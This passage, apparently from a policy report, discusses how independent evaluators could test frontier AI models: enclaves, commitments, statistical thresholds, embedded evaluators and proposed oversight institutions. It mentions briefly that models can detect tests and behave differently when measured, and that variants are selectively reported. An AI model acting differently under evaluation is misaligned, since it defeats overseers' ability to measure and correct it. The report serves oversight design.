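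Companies face the same temptation. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that one leading AI company tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. Luck alone can make such a score misleading. If 27 equally good models took a 50-question test and each had a 60% chance of getting any question right, the best score would typically be about 37, or 74%. A government that wanted a model to look harmless could likewise test many variants and report the lowest score.

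Separating promotion from safety regulation helps, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took years to lose the AEC's habits. National advantage is harder to separate from safety, because every part of a government has some interest in its country's power.

### Dependence on whoever supplies access

Outside evaluators usually get to test a frontier model because the developer has agreed to it or is paying for it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developer controls the terms either way. Developers have reportedly limited what evaluators could see and demanded results very quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like access, but tensions over publishing the findings soon arose.

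Public bodies have depended on others in similar ways. AISI needs the goodwill of both the developers and the White House. UNSCOM needed American equipment, and NIST needed the NSA's cryptographers. The bodies that coped best had alternatives. JASON survived losing one customer because it had several. The IAEA could collect its own samples and compare documents itself, which let it contradict a government that had supplied it with intelligence.

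GAO avoided the problem by testing the models as a customer. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers didn't know about the tests, so they could not set conditions or prepare their models. GAO also asked outside experts whether the bombs and grid attacks would work. But a customer can test a model only after its release, and can't look inside it. Trask and colleagues list several tests that require a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), such as examining its internal activity while it answers.

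When a tester can't publish, the developer is also free to describe the test as it likes. After OpenAI submitted its Astra model for government review, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive", according to CBS News, but nobody outside the review could check whether the reviewers agreed.

### Clearances and careers against dissent

Oppenheimer lost his clearance, Tamplin lost most of his staff, and the OPCW investigated Henderson for breaching confidentiality. The reasons varied, and none of the three was a fully reliable witness, but in each case colleagues with doubts could see that voicing them was risky.

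The dissenters were often at least partly wrong, as Gofman, Tamplin and Henderson probably were. Institutions can't protect only the dissenters who turn out to be right, because nobody knows in advance who they are. A mistaken dissenter can still be useful. The dispute with Gofman and Tamplin, for example, led to an outside review of the radiation limit.

Clearances give an agency some control over its critics. In November 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer said that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He may well be right about most of them at present, but the government decides who gets a clearance, so it could fix the lack of clearances.

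### Ways to check a finding that nobody can publish

A rival team can repeat the work in secret. Los Alamos and Livermore do this for each other's warheads, and two groups of AI testers could do the same with a model. It works best if the teams write their own questions and build their own tools, because otherwise they may repeat each other's mistakes. Few people know enough about weapons or advanced hacking to staff a second team, and each new team could also leak the secret.

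Cleared outside reviewers are cheaper and can be more independent. JASON's members had university careers to return to, so they could risk annoying a sponsor. But they needed the sponsor to ask the question and to release the answer. The public also has to trust a few people whose evidence it can't see. Reviewers can make that trust easier by stating how confident they are and where they disagreed, as the biosecurity board did when it published its 12 to 6 vote.

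A tester can also keep the questions secret and publish the scores. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on subjects with both harmless and dangerous uses, which Scale AI developed with CAISSI. Scale withheld the questions and tested about 30 models. The best were right about 67% of the time.

Readers of such scores can't judge the questions, and the questions may not stay secret. Trask and colleagues explain that anyone who tests a proprietary model over the internet in the ordinary way shows the questions to its owner. The evaluator then has to trust the company not to let them into its training data.

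### Testing a secret model with secret questions

Engineers have a partial solution to this problem, called a secure enclave. This is computer hardware that encrypts everything a program holds in memory, so that even the owner of the machine should be unable to read it. The chip also signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software that is running. A developer and an evaluator who don't trust each other can then proceed as follows:

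1. One side starts the enclave, and both check the signed fingerprint against the software they agreed to use.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
3. Both sides approve the code that will run the test. They can hide parts of it, if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

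*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a public log. The enclave signs a statement linking the score to a particular model and test, and anyone can look it up later. A user can then check that the model answering their questions is the audited one. This would make it hard for a company to submit a safe model for testing and sell a different one.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Running a small version of Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the pieces of text a model handles), compared with 12 cents on a graphics chip without an enclave. The model also had to be compressed to fit into memory. It scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9%, partly because of the compression. A difference that large could put a model on the other side of a safety threshold.

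Trask and colleagues used a graphics chip with a built-in enclave, which adds less than 5% to the computing work. They tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that no model had processed before, covering subjects such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute also tested the model with its own secret prompts. Trask and colleagues believe this was the first time anyone had protected one organisation's frontier-class model and another's secret test in this way.

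Many of the paper's authors work at Google, and the evaluators had to trust the company at several points. Google owned the model and the cloud computers, and its services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Some of the model's code was proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The paper describes how the test worked but doesn't give the model's scores. The test used a fairly small model that fit on one chip, while the largest models would need many connected chips.

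An enclave's guarantee also depends on the chip's manufacturer. It fails if the manufacturer's secret keys leak or the manufacturer conspires with the cloud company. Most businesses can accept that risk, but a foreign government may doubt that an American chipmaker would refuse a request from the NSA.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware. They let a developer prove mathematically that a model produced a particular result without revealing the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls them a stronger alternative to enclaves but notes that the time and memory they need vary greatly with the model and the length of the text. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such method as orders of magnitude slower than theirs.

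Neither technology can show whether the questions were good. An enclave would correctly run a test that was too easy, or compare the score with a threshold that made no sense, so someone who understands the subject still has to read the questions.

### Promising now to publish later

A cryptographic commitment lets a tester fix a result today and reveal it later. Let m be the full report and r a long random number. The tester publishes

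c = H(r, m)

where H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Nobody can work back from c to the report, and nobody can feasibly find a different report that gives the same c. When the secrecy ends, the tester publishes r and m, and anyone can recalculate c and check that it matches.

The random number matters because m may be easy to guess. A test with 50 questions has only 51 possible scores. If the tester hashed the score alone, a reader could hash all 51 and see which one matched.

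*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that developers also commit to facts about a model, such as its training data, without revealing them. *Artemis* (2024) explains that when a zero-knowledge proof hides the model, a checker can't tell which model the proof is about unless the developer has already committed to one. The paper also warns that adding the commitment is becoming a significant part of the computation.

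*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a system in which testers commit to results on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, before revealing them. The ledger is useful if many testers take part, but a single government body could print its commitment in a parliamentary record instead.

A commitment stops a tester from secretly rewriting a report after an accident, but it doesn't show that the report was correct. A dishonest tester could also commit to several contradictory reports and later reveal only the convenient one, unless it had to number its commitments and eventually reveal them all. The tester can also refuse to reveal anything.

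Dated release deals with that refusal by publishing a report on a fixed day unless somebody gives a reason to wait. GAO did something similar on a small scale with its audit report, which it dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November. The release date has to come while the answer still matters. The advice against the hydrogen bomb came out in the 1970s, when the answer no longer mattered. The body that wrote the report should not be the only one that can extend the delay.

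Dissenters need a safe way to reach legislators. The weapons laboratories' letters give red teams such a route once a year, but an individual scientist with an urgent objection also needs protection from losing a job or a clearance. Legislators can be poor judges too. A scientist with doubts about reactors, for example, needed a route to someone in Congress outside the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

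### Thirty right answers out of fifty

Suppose a tester counts a model as dangerous if it can answer at least 65% of a certain kind of secret question about hacking. The tester asks a model 50 such questions, and it answers 30 correctly, or 60%, so it appears to be below the threshold.

But the tester could have chosen 50 other questions and got a different score. Wilson's formula, a standard way to estimate this uncertainty, gives the range of true success rates that fit the result. With a score p, n questions, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the range are

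(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.6 and n = 50, the interval is 0.593 ± 0.131, or about 46% to 72%. The 65% threshold is well inside that range, so the test doesn't show whether the model's true rate is above or below it. A model with a true rate of exactly 65% would get 30 or fewer right about 27% of the time. With this threshold, any score from 26 to 39 out of 50 is inconclusive.

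If the model got 360 out of 600 questions right, its score would still be 60%, but the range would shrink to about 56–64%. Roughly 350 questions would be just enough to put a score of 60% clearly below the threshold. However, the formula accounts only for luck, so if the tester gave the model poor tools, its real ability could be above the whole range.

In the first hypothetical case, one security agency does everything, as critics say of the NSA's process. It sets the threshold, runs the test, and records "below threshold". It may tell the developer, but the public sees at most those two words. The developer launches the model without giving trusted partners early access, as it would for a dangerous model. Nobody outside knows that the test had only 50 questions, so nobody asks for more. With a test that short, a model with a true rate of 70% would wrongly score below the threshold about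 22% of the time. If hackers later used the model to attack a hospital, outsiders might not see the score of 30 until an investigation.

A civilian institute that tests by invitation, as AISI does, has more freedom to explain the result. It can tell the developer that the test was inconclusive and offer to write 300 more questions. But writing them takes experts and time, and the institute can't delay the developer's planned launch. If it complains publicly, the developer may not let it test the next model. It might compromise by reporting that the model "did not reach" the threshold, which is true but would falsely reassure readers, just as the agency's verdict does.

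*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that companies give their full results to government safety institutes, which would publish summaries. In this example, the summary would be useful only if it included the number of questions and the range, neither of which would help a hacker.

The weapons laboratories suggest a third design. A second team writes its own 50 questions of the same difficulty, and the model gets 36 right. The combined score is now 66 out of 100, with a range of about 56–75%, which is above the threshold but still inconclusive. Then a cleared outside reviewer reads the first team's records and finds that four of the wrong answers came from a program crash. If the model would otherwise have got those right, its first score should have been 34 out of 50, or 68%.

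The director has to send ministers and legislators all these figures and the reviewer's criticism. Under the laboratories' own rule, a warhead passes only if its margin is larger than the uncertainty. That rule would lead to the same conclusion here, because the first team's margin was 5 percentage points and the uncertainty was about 12.

This design is slower and needs at least twice as many experts. It also leaves open what politicians should do with an inconclusive result. They could treat the model as dangerous until further tests clear it, or let the company launch it and watch for trouble. If they allowed the launch, they would at least know they were taking a risk. The public might still learn nothing, unless someone required the director to publish a verdict of "below", "above" or "not settled".

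### Where the cases don't carry over to AI

The AEC controlled the bombs and owned the data, so a reviewer with a clearance could see the relevant data. Companies own the frontier models, so a reviewer may need permission from both the government and the company. Many of the best experts also work for these companies. The government can classify its own test results, but it can't order a private developer to hand over a model as easily as it could order Los Alamos to show Livermore its data.

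Private ownership gives dissenters more freedom to speak out when they resign. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned publicly that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, CBS News reported. A weapons designer can also resign, but secrecy law would limit what he could say about the work.

AI also changes much faster than most of the technologies in these cases. Plutonium ages over decades, so JASON could take two years to review the evidence. A developer can change a model in weeks, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version should not automatically apply to the next. GAO published its results at least five months after its tests, and companies could have fixed the weaknesses or introduced new ones by then.

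Usefully, this speed also makes some secrets expire sooner, such as software flaws that people soon patch. But anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it unpatched, so a method for getting past its safeguards may stay dangerous for years.

Inspectors will also find fewer physical traces. Copying a model onto a few disks produces no tremor and leaves no residue for a swab to pick up. Large data centres are visible from the air, but a satellite picture doesn't show whether the computers inside are training a hacking agent or a weather model.

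Many remedies from older cases rely on disclosure, which may achieve less with AI. Rost gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but any reviewer with access and statistical training could assess it. With frontier models, Rost argues, even full access to the weights and training records doesn't solve the problem, because recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. A model, unlike a plutonium pit, might behave differently when it is measured, and a rival team could then repeat a test perfectly and get the same wrong answer.

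## Proposed institutions for AI

Most proposals for better testing of frontier models would change whom the testers depend on. An enlarged national centre would depend on Congress and the president, a defence research centre on its sponsor, a private verifier on fees, and an evaluator inside a company on that company's goodwill. More ambitious schemes would put AI development itself under government control or send international inspectors to data centres.

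### CAISI+, a larger national centre

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes enlarging the American centre, which was still called CAISI when the memo was written, into "CAISI+". The enlarged centre would stay in the Commerce Department. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception, assess emergencies for the president, and fund research on keeping AI systems reliable and under control. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, roughly seven to 15 times the existing centre's budget, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

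Some tests require a model's weights, so CAISI+ would have its own computers, where testers could examine a model's internal activity without relying on the developer's machines. The memo cites an estimate that this would take 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train one version of Llama 3.1. The computers would have to be cut off from other networks and secure enough to resist the most capable foreign states, because the companies' weights stored on them would be an obvious target.

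They would still rely on other departments for the most secret work. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's summary of its memo, says Commerce would have to use the Energy and Defense Departments' secure rooms and computers. The plan also exempts sensitive commercial information from freedom-of-information law, which would probably encourage companies to share more. But the public got the AEC's accident study and JASON's summary on plutonium through information requests, so the exemption should cover the companies' secrets and not the centre's conclusions about them.

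The law would make the director the principal adviser to the president and the National Security Council on AI risks. The director could put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior officials. This would give a civilian scientist the access that the present centre lacks. Commerce, unlike the NSA, does not break into foreign networks, so it has no offensive use for the flaws it finds.

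However, a president is likely to want someone loyal in such a job, and the White House took only days to remove a director it disliked in April 2026. The memo's safeguards are a five-year authorisation from Congress, annual reports to Congress, a review by the Government Accountability Office after three years, and a National Academies study of the centre's scientific rigour. The Academies' study is the most useful, since a similar outside review helped settle the radiation dispute in 1972. But none of these safeguards would have prevented officials from halting CAISI's reports in June 2026. The memo includes neither a duty to publish test results nor protection for the director against dismissal.

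CAISI+ would also keep the existing centre's duty to support American technological leadership. The memo cites NIST's encryption standards as the model, which is fair for most of them but not for Dual EC.

### Defence research centres as assessors

Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists would leave the NSA's classified hacking tests in place and add someone to check them. The Defense Department would choose assessors from among the federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), non-profit laboratories that each work mainly for one government sponsor. Liu suggests four:

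- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

They would work between the developers and the agencies, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

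The laboratories already have secure buildings and technical staff, so they could start fairly soon. Their sponsor agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from AI companies. Liu concludes that the laboratories have no stake in whether a model counts as a covered frontier model.

That is convincing for the companies, but much less so for the government. Liu lists the laboratories' existing relationships with the agencies as a qualification, but those relationships are also the main reason to doubt that a laboratory would tell the NSA its test was poor. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would be choosing who assesses one of its own agencies. JASON could stop working for DARPA because it had other customers, whereas a laboratory that left its one main sponsor would have to lay off staff.

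An assessor can still catch many mistakes without defying its funder. Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's work even though they have the same funder. If the Pentagon asked two of Liu's four laboratories to write separate tests, it would probably discover a crashed program or a badly chosen set of questions. The public would learn nothing from this unless the assessors' reports had to go to Congress unaltered, as the weapons laboratories' letters do. Separate tests also wouldn't affect the NSA's choice between exploiting a flaw and reporting it.

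Liu's other recommendation is easier to support. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. An electricity company could then see whether it qualified for early access to a dangerous model, and could complain if officials passed it over for a better-connected rival.

### Licensed verifiers

An independent verification organization, or IVO, would be a private body licensed to judge whether an AI system meets set requirements. Kalkar and colleagues describe steps that several American states have already taken toward this model. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations earn the designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers do not have to hire one. Illinois went further in July, requiring large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit for catastrophic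 risks every year from 2028. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment every six months by verifiers licensed through the Commerce Department.

Private verifiers have a conflict of interest because they want their clients to come back. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could try another. Shopping around works even without corruption, because honest verifiers make mistakes. If each verifier independently has a 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, a company that can consult five and publish only the best result has a 41% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.9⁵).

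Kalkar and colleagues would make companies pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would pick the verifier and pay it, and neither the companies nor the verifiers would help govern the fund. Drug companies already pay fees that support the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews, and a similar levy on companies pays for the board that oversees American auditors. Verifiers could not sell advice to the companies they judge. If a company refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator would make a binding decision, and the verifier could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. That last rule is good because it stops a company from passing by withholding evidence.

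The fund deals with shopping around, but it doesn't make verifiers fully independent. They would need a licence, which under the federal bills would come from a department that answers to the president. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a non-governmental body could do the licensing, as happens with American engineering degrees. They also admit that qualified evaluators are few, that many of them move in the same social circles as the companies' staff, and that nobody has yet set up the institutions to certify them.

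The company and the licensing body would get the full findings, while the public would get a structured statement of what the verifier tested, the overall result and its limits. That is much more than the NSA's procedure provides. But a private verifier without clearances couldn't judge a test on nuclear weapons or advanced hacking, so a licensed market would complement a government tester but couldn't replace it.

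Many of the people who recommend more auditing have a stake in it. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked auditing protocols seventh among the most important priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells audits and evaluations to AI companies and governments. They disclosed this fully and had independent reviewers check for bias, which is better practice than most. Kalkar and colleagues also belong to organisations that promote or carry out evaluation. These interests don't make the recommendations wrong, but legislators should also hear from people who have no stake in auditing.

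### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside their offices with access like an employee's. The best argument for this is that testing a model shortly before its release, as outsiders used to do, can be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. A tester who sees only the model also can't check some risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether anyone monitors the agents that its own staff use.

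Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies worried that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want approval over the full text of reports, and Anthropic said the account did not describe all of its discussions. More than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for evaluators to control their own findings and be protected from retaliation.

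Ten days later Anthropic gave six people from METR laptops, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of a model's architecture, and METR can tell readers what kind of material was removed and whether it agrees with the removal. These terms apply only to the top level of a three-level scheme. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

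Early results from external review are encouraging. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on a private version of the company's report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic allowed METR to say whether any redactions affected the conclusions. After a review in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version of an earlier risk report, so the reviewers seem to have some influence on what the company tells the public.

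OpenAI's version is more limited. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI in any substantive talks with employees who haven't been approved, and that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

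*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another of Apollo's terms, which bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. The rule keeps gossip out of the reports. It also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence most likely to embarrass it, although Apollo can tell readers when the company refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz seems right that people should be glad OpenAI has let credible evaluators in and should also say plainly that it hasn't kept Altman's promise.

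An embedded evaluator depends on the host's permission, and there is direct evidence that this affects its work. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings but admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

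Financial ties can make the problem worse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that, to be independent, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic directly pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. METR is in a stronger position because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It could survive if Anthropic asked it to leave, but it would lose its access.

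Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A bigger flaw in the comparison is that a bank can't remove its examiners.

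Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to give evaluators embarrassing information.

### A legal right of access

A national institute with a legal right to test models would not depend on companies to invite it back. No single proposal sets out the whole design, but several contain parts of it. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that the White House study whether CAISI+ needs the power to require access to models and to demand evidence after an accident, as American transport investigators can. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a series of steps. Companies would first notify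 the government of large training runs and share their own safety results. Public institutes would later run their own tests, perhaps with access to the weights, and a regulator might eventually decide whether a company could release a model.

The right would need limits, which could be modeled on the EU's Digital Services Act. Under that law, researchers who want data from a large online platform must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and the company can propose another way to meet it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for AI, with an arbitrator to settle disputes. If METR and Redwood had been working for an institute with this right, they could have demanded the missing transcripts on their first visit.

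A right of access could also help spies. If an institute can demand any unreleased model and works closely with an intelligence agency, the agency could use it to get new hacking tools early. Developers would have good reason to fear this, and so would foreign governments whose citizens use the same models. A law could address this concern by allowing the institute to use models only for safety tests, requiring a log of everyone who handles them, and forbidding transfers to intelligence agencies. UNSCOM's experience suggests some caution about relying on such a law, since its inspectors didn't know that American agents were using their teams. Someone outside both the institute and the agency would therefore have to audit the log.

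A British law would have little power over American developers until they sell a model in Britain, whereas an American law would apply to them. However, a legal right to see everything would do little for the public if officials could stop the institute from publishing. METR, which has no legal powers, publicly disclosed more about Anthropic's models in November 2026 than CAISSI did.

### A government or allied project

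Some writers have considered what would happen if the US government took over the development of the most advanced AI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether it should. She asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens, and proposes seven features, which include:

- a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block new training runs;
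- fixed danger thresholds at which work must stop, and ways for both junior staff and leaders to call an emergency pause;
- a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe and is separate from the people managing that risk;
- a channel for dissent that has to resolve a complaint, with a stand-in to represent the complainant anonymously.

She also wants staff to report dangerous abilities well before a model reaches the point where work must stop. She bases her plan for urgent warnings on CRITIC, a system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, around 1960, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

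Belfield prefers a joint project between the United States, its allies and companies. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb competing projects. He argues that it could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one company or one country. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) also favour working with allies, but their first concern is defence. They want governments to be able to judge for themselves what hostile states could do with advanced AI, which may require combining secret data with the companies' models. Evaluators would describe the risks, and elected governments would weigh them against the benefits.

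A central project would remove some of the obstacles testers face now. Reviewers with clearances could see all the relevant data, as they can at the weapons laboratories, and no company could cite trade secrets or a launch date as a reason to limit testing.

But everyone who could stop the project would belong to a government that had staked its prestige on finishing it. The AEC's commissioners were in that position, and they hid a study that made their reactors look dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving the board binding powers, so that it would not have to persuade the project's leaders. The AEC had no such board and might have done better with one. However, the 2025 dismissal from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggests that a law may not protect the board's members. If the board halted the project amid intelligence reports of a Chinese lead, it would be under far more pressure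 than any reactor regulator. Its members would also need security clearances, which the government could revoke.

A single project would also end the competition between developers. Today researchers can compare different companies' models, and companies have reason to point out their rivals' failures. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separate teams for different kinds of safety research, which would preserve some of this comparison and criticism. Two full laboratories, like Los Alamos and Livermore, would preserve more of it.

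Allies could provide an outside check if they had their own scientists in the project and could publicly withdraw them. They would need that right in writing because the US government can abandon an informal understanding, as it did when Britain went 17 days without new American models.

### An international agency

Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would help countries share research and the benefits of AI, and check that their domestic rules for frontier models meet a common standard. It could grow out of the existing network of national AI institutes, starting with shared tests and moving on to inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would give the agency some force by barring countries without a certified system of rules from importing the most advanced chips.

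The plan depends on chips being easier to control than algorithms. Belfield counts six to 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of sensitive nuclear equipment, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain. Each advanced chip would have an identity number in a register, and inspectors would do random checks for smuggling.

Inspectors could also look for secret training runs without reading anyone's data. One method he describes is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with work that the owner hasn't declared. Suppose a secret run uses a share f of the registered chips and inspectors challenge k of them. The chance that they miss the run entirely is about

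(1 − f)^k

If a run uses 5% of the registered chips, 100 random challenges have only a 0.6% chance of missing it. If it uses 0.1%, that chance is 90%, but 100 new challenges every day for 30 days reduce it to about 5%. Random checks are therefore an easy way to find any large run on registered chips, but they can't find one on unregistered chips. The IAEA has the same difficulty with undeclared uranium.

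Belfield acknowledges that his schemes would be much less attractive if developers could make powerful models with far less computing power or spread the work over many sites. There is already some reason for concern, since China's GLM-5.2 came close to American models released only months earlier, despite American controls on chip exports.

Politics is a harder problem than detection. The threat to withhold chips would work on countries that need to buy them, but the agency would most need to inspect the United States and China. The United States runs the export controls and is home to most of the leading developers. China has the resources to make more of its own chips, and would have reason to see the agreement as American policy presented as international. If either country refused entry, the agency could report it, much as the IAEA reported Iran, and wait for governments to act. Both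 countries might also fear that inspectors in a data centre would learn things useful for spying on it or bombing it, since the United States used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

Belfield replies that the nuclear system also took decades to build, and that each step is useful before the next one exists. Joint tests by national institutes, for example, need no treaty. Zelikow and colleagues likewise propose starting with a small group of allies and widening it later. This makes agreement easier but leaves out China, and a group that began as an American alliance may struggle to convince China later that its inspectors are neutral.

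Belfield would have the agency both spread the benefits of AI and police its risks, and these two jobs could also conflict. The AEC did badly when it had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. The case for combining the jobs is that most countries have no frontier developers and would want something in return for accepting inspections. Giving each job its own staff and budget would reduce the conflict.

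### What each design eases and worsens

Each design can ease one of the five conflicts and make another worse:

| Design | Conflict it eases most | Conflict it is most likely to worsen |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI+ | Dependence on access, since it has its own secure computers | Secrecy against checking, through the freedom-of-information exemption |
| FFRDC assessors | Secrecy against checking, by giving secret tests a second opinion | Careers against dissent, since the assessors work for the Pentagon |
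| Licensed verifiers | Dependence on access, if a common fund pays and an arbitrator rules on evidence | Careers against dissent, if verifiers fear for their licences or, without a fund, their clients |
| Embedded evaluators | Secrecy against checking, if they can publish and explain redactions | Dependence on access, since the host can end it |
| Legal right of access | Dependence on access | Using a weakness against warning people, if security agencies get the models |
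| Government or allied project | Dependence on access, since the government holds the models | Promotion and national advantage against safety |
| International agency | National advantage against safety, if rival powers accept the same inspectors | Dependence on access, since a state can shut inspectors out |
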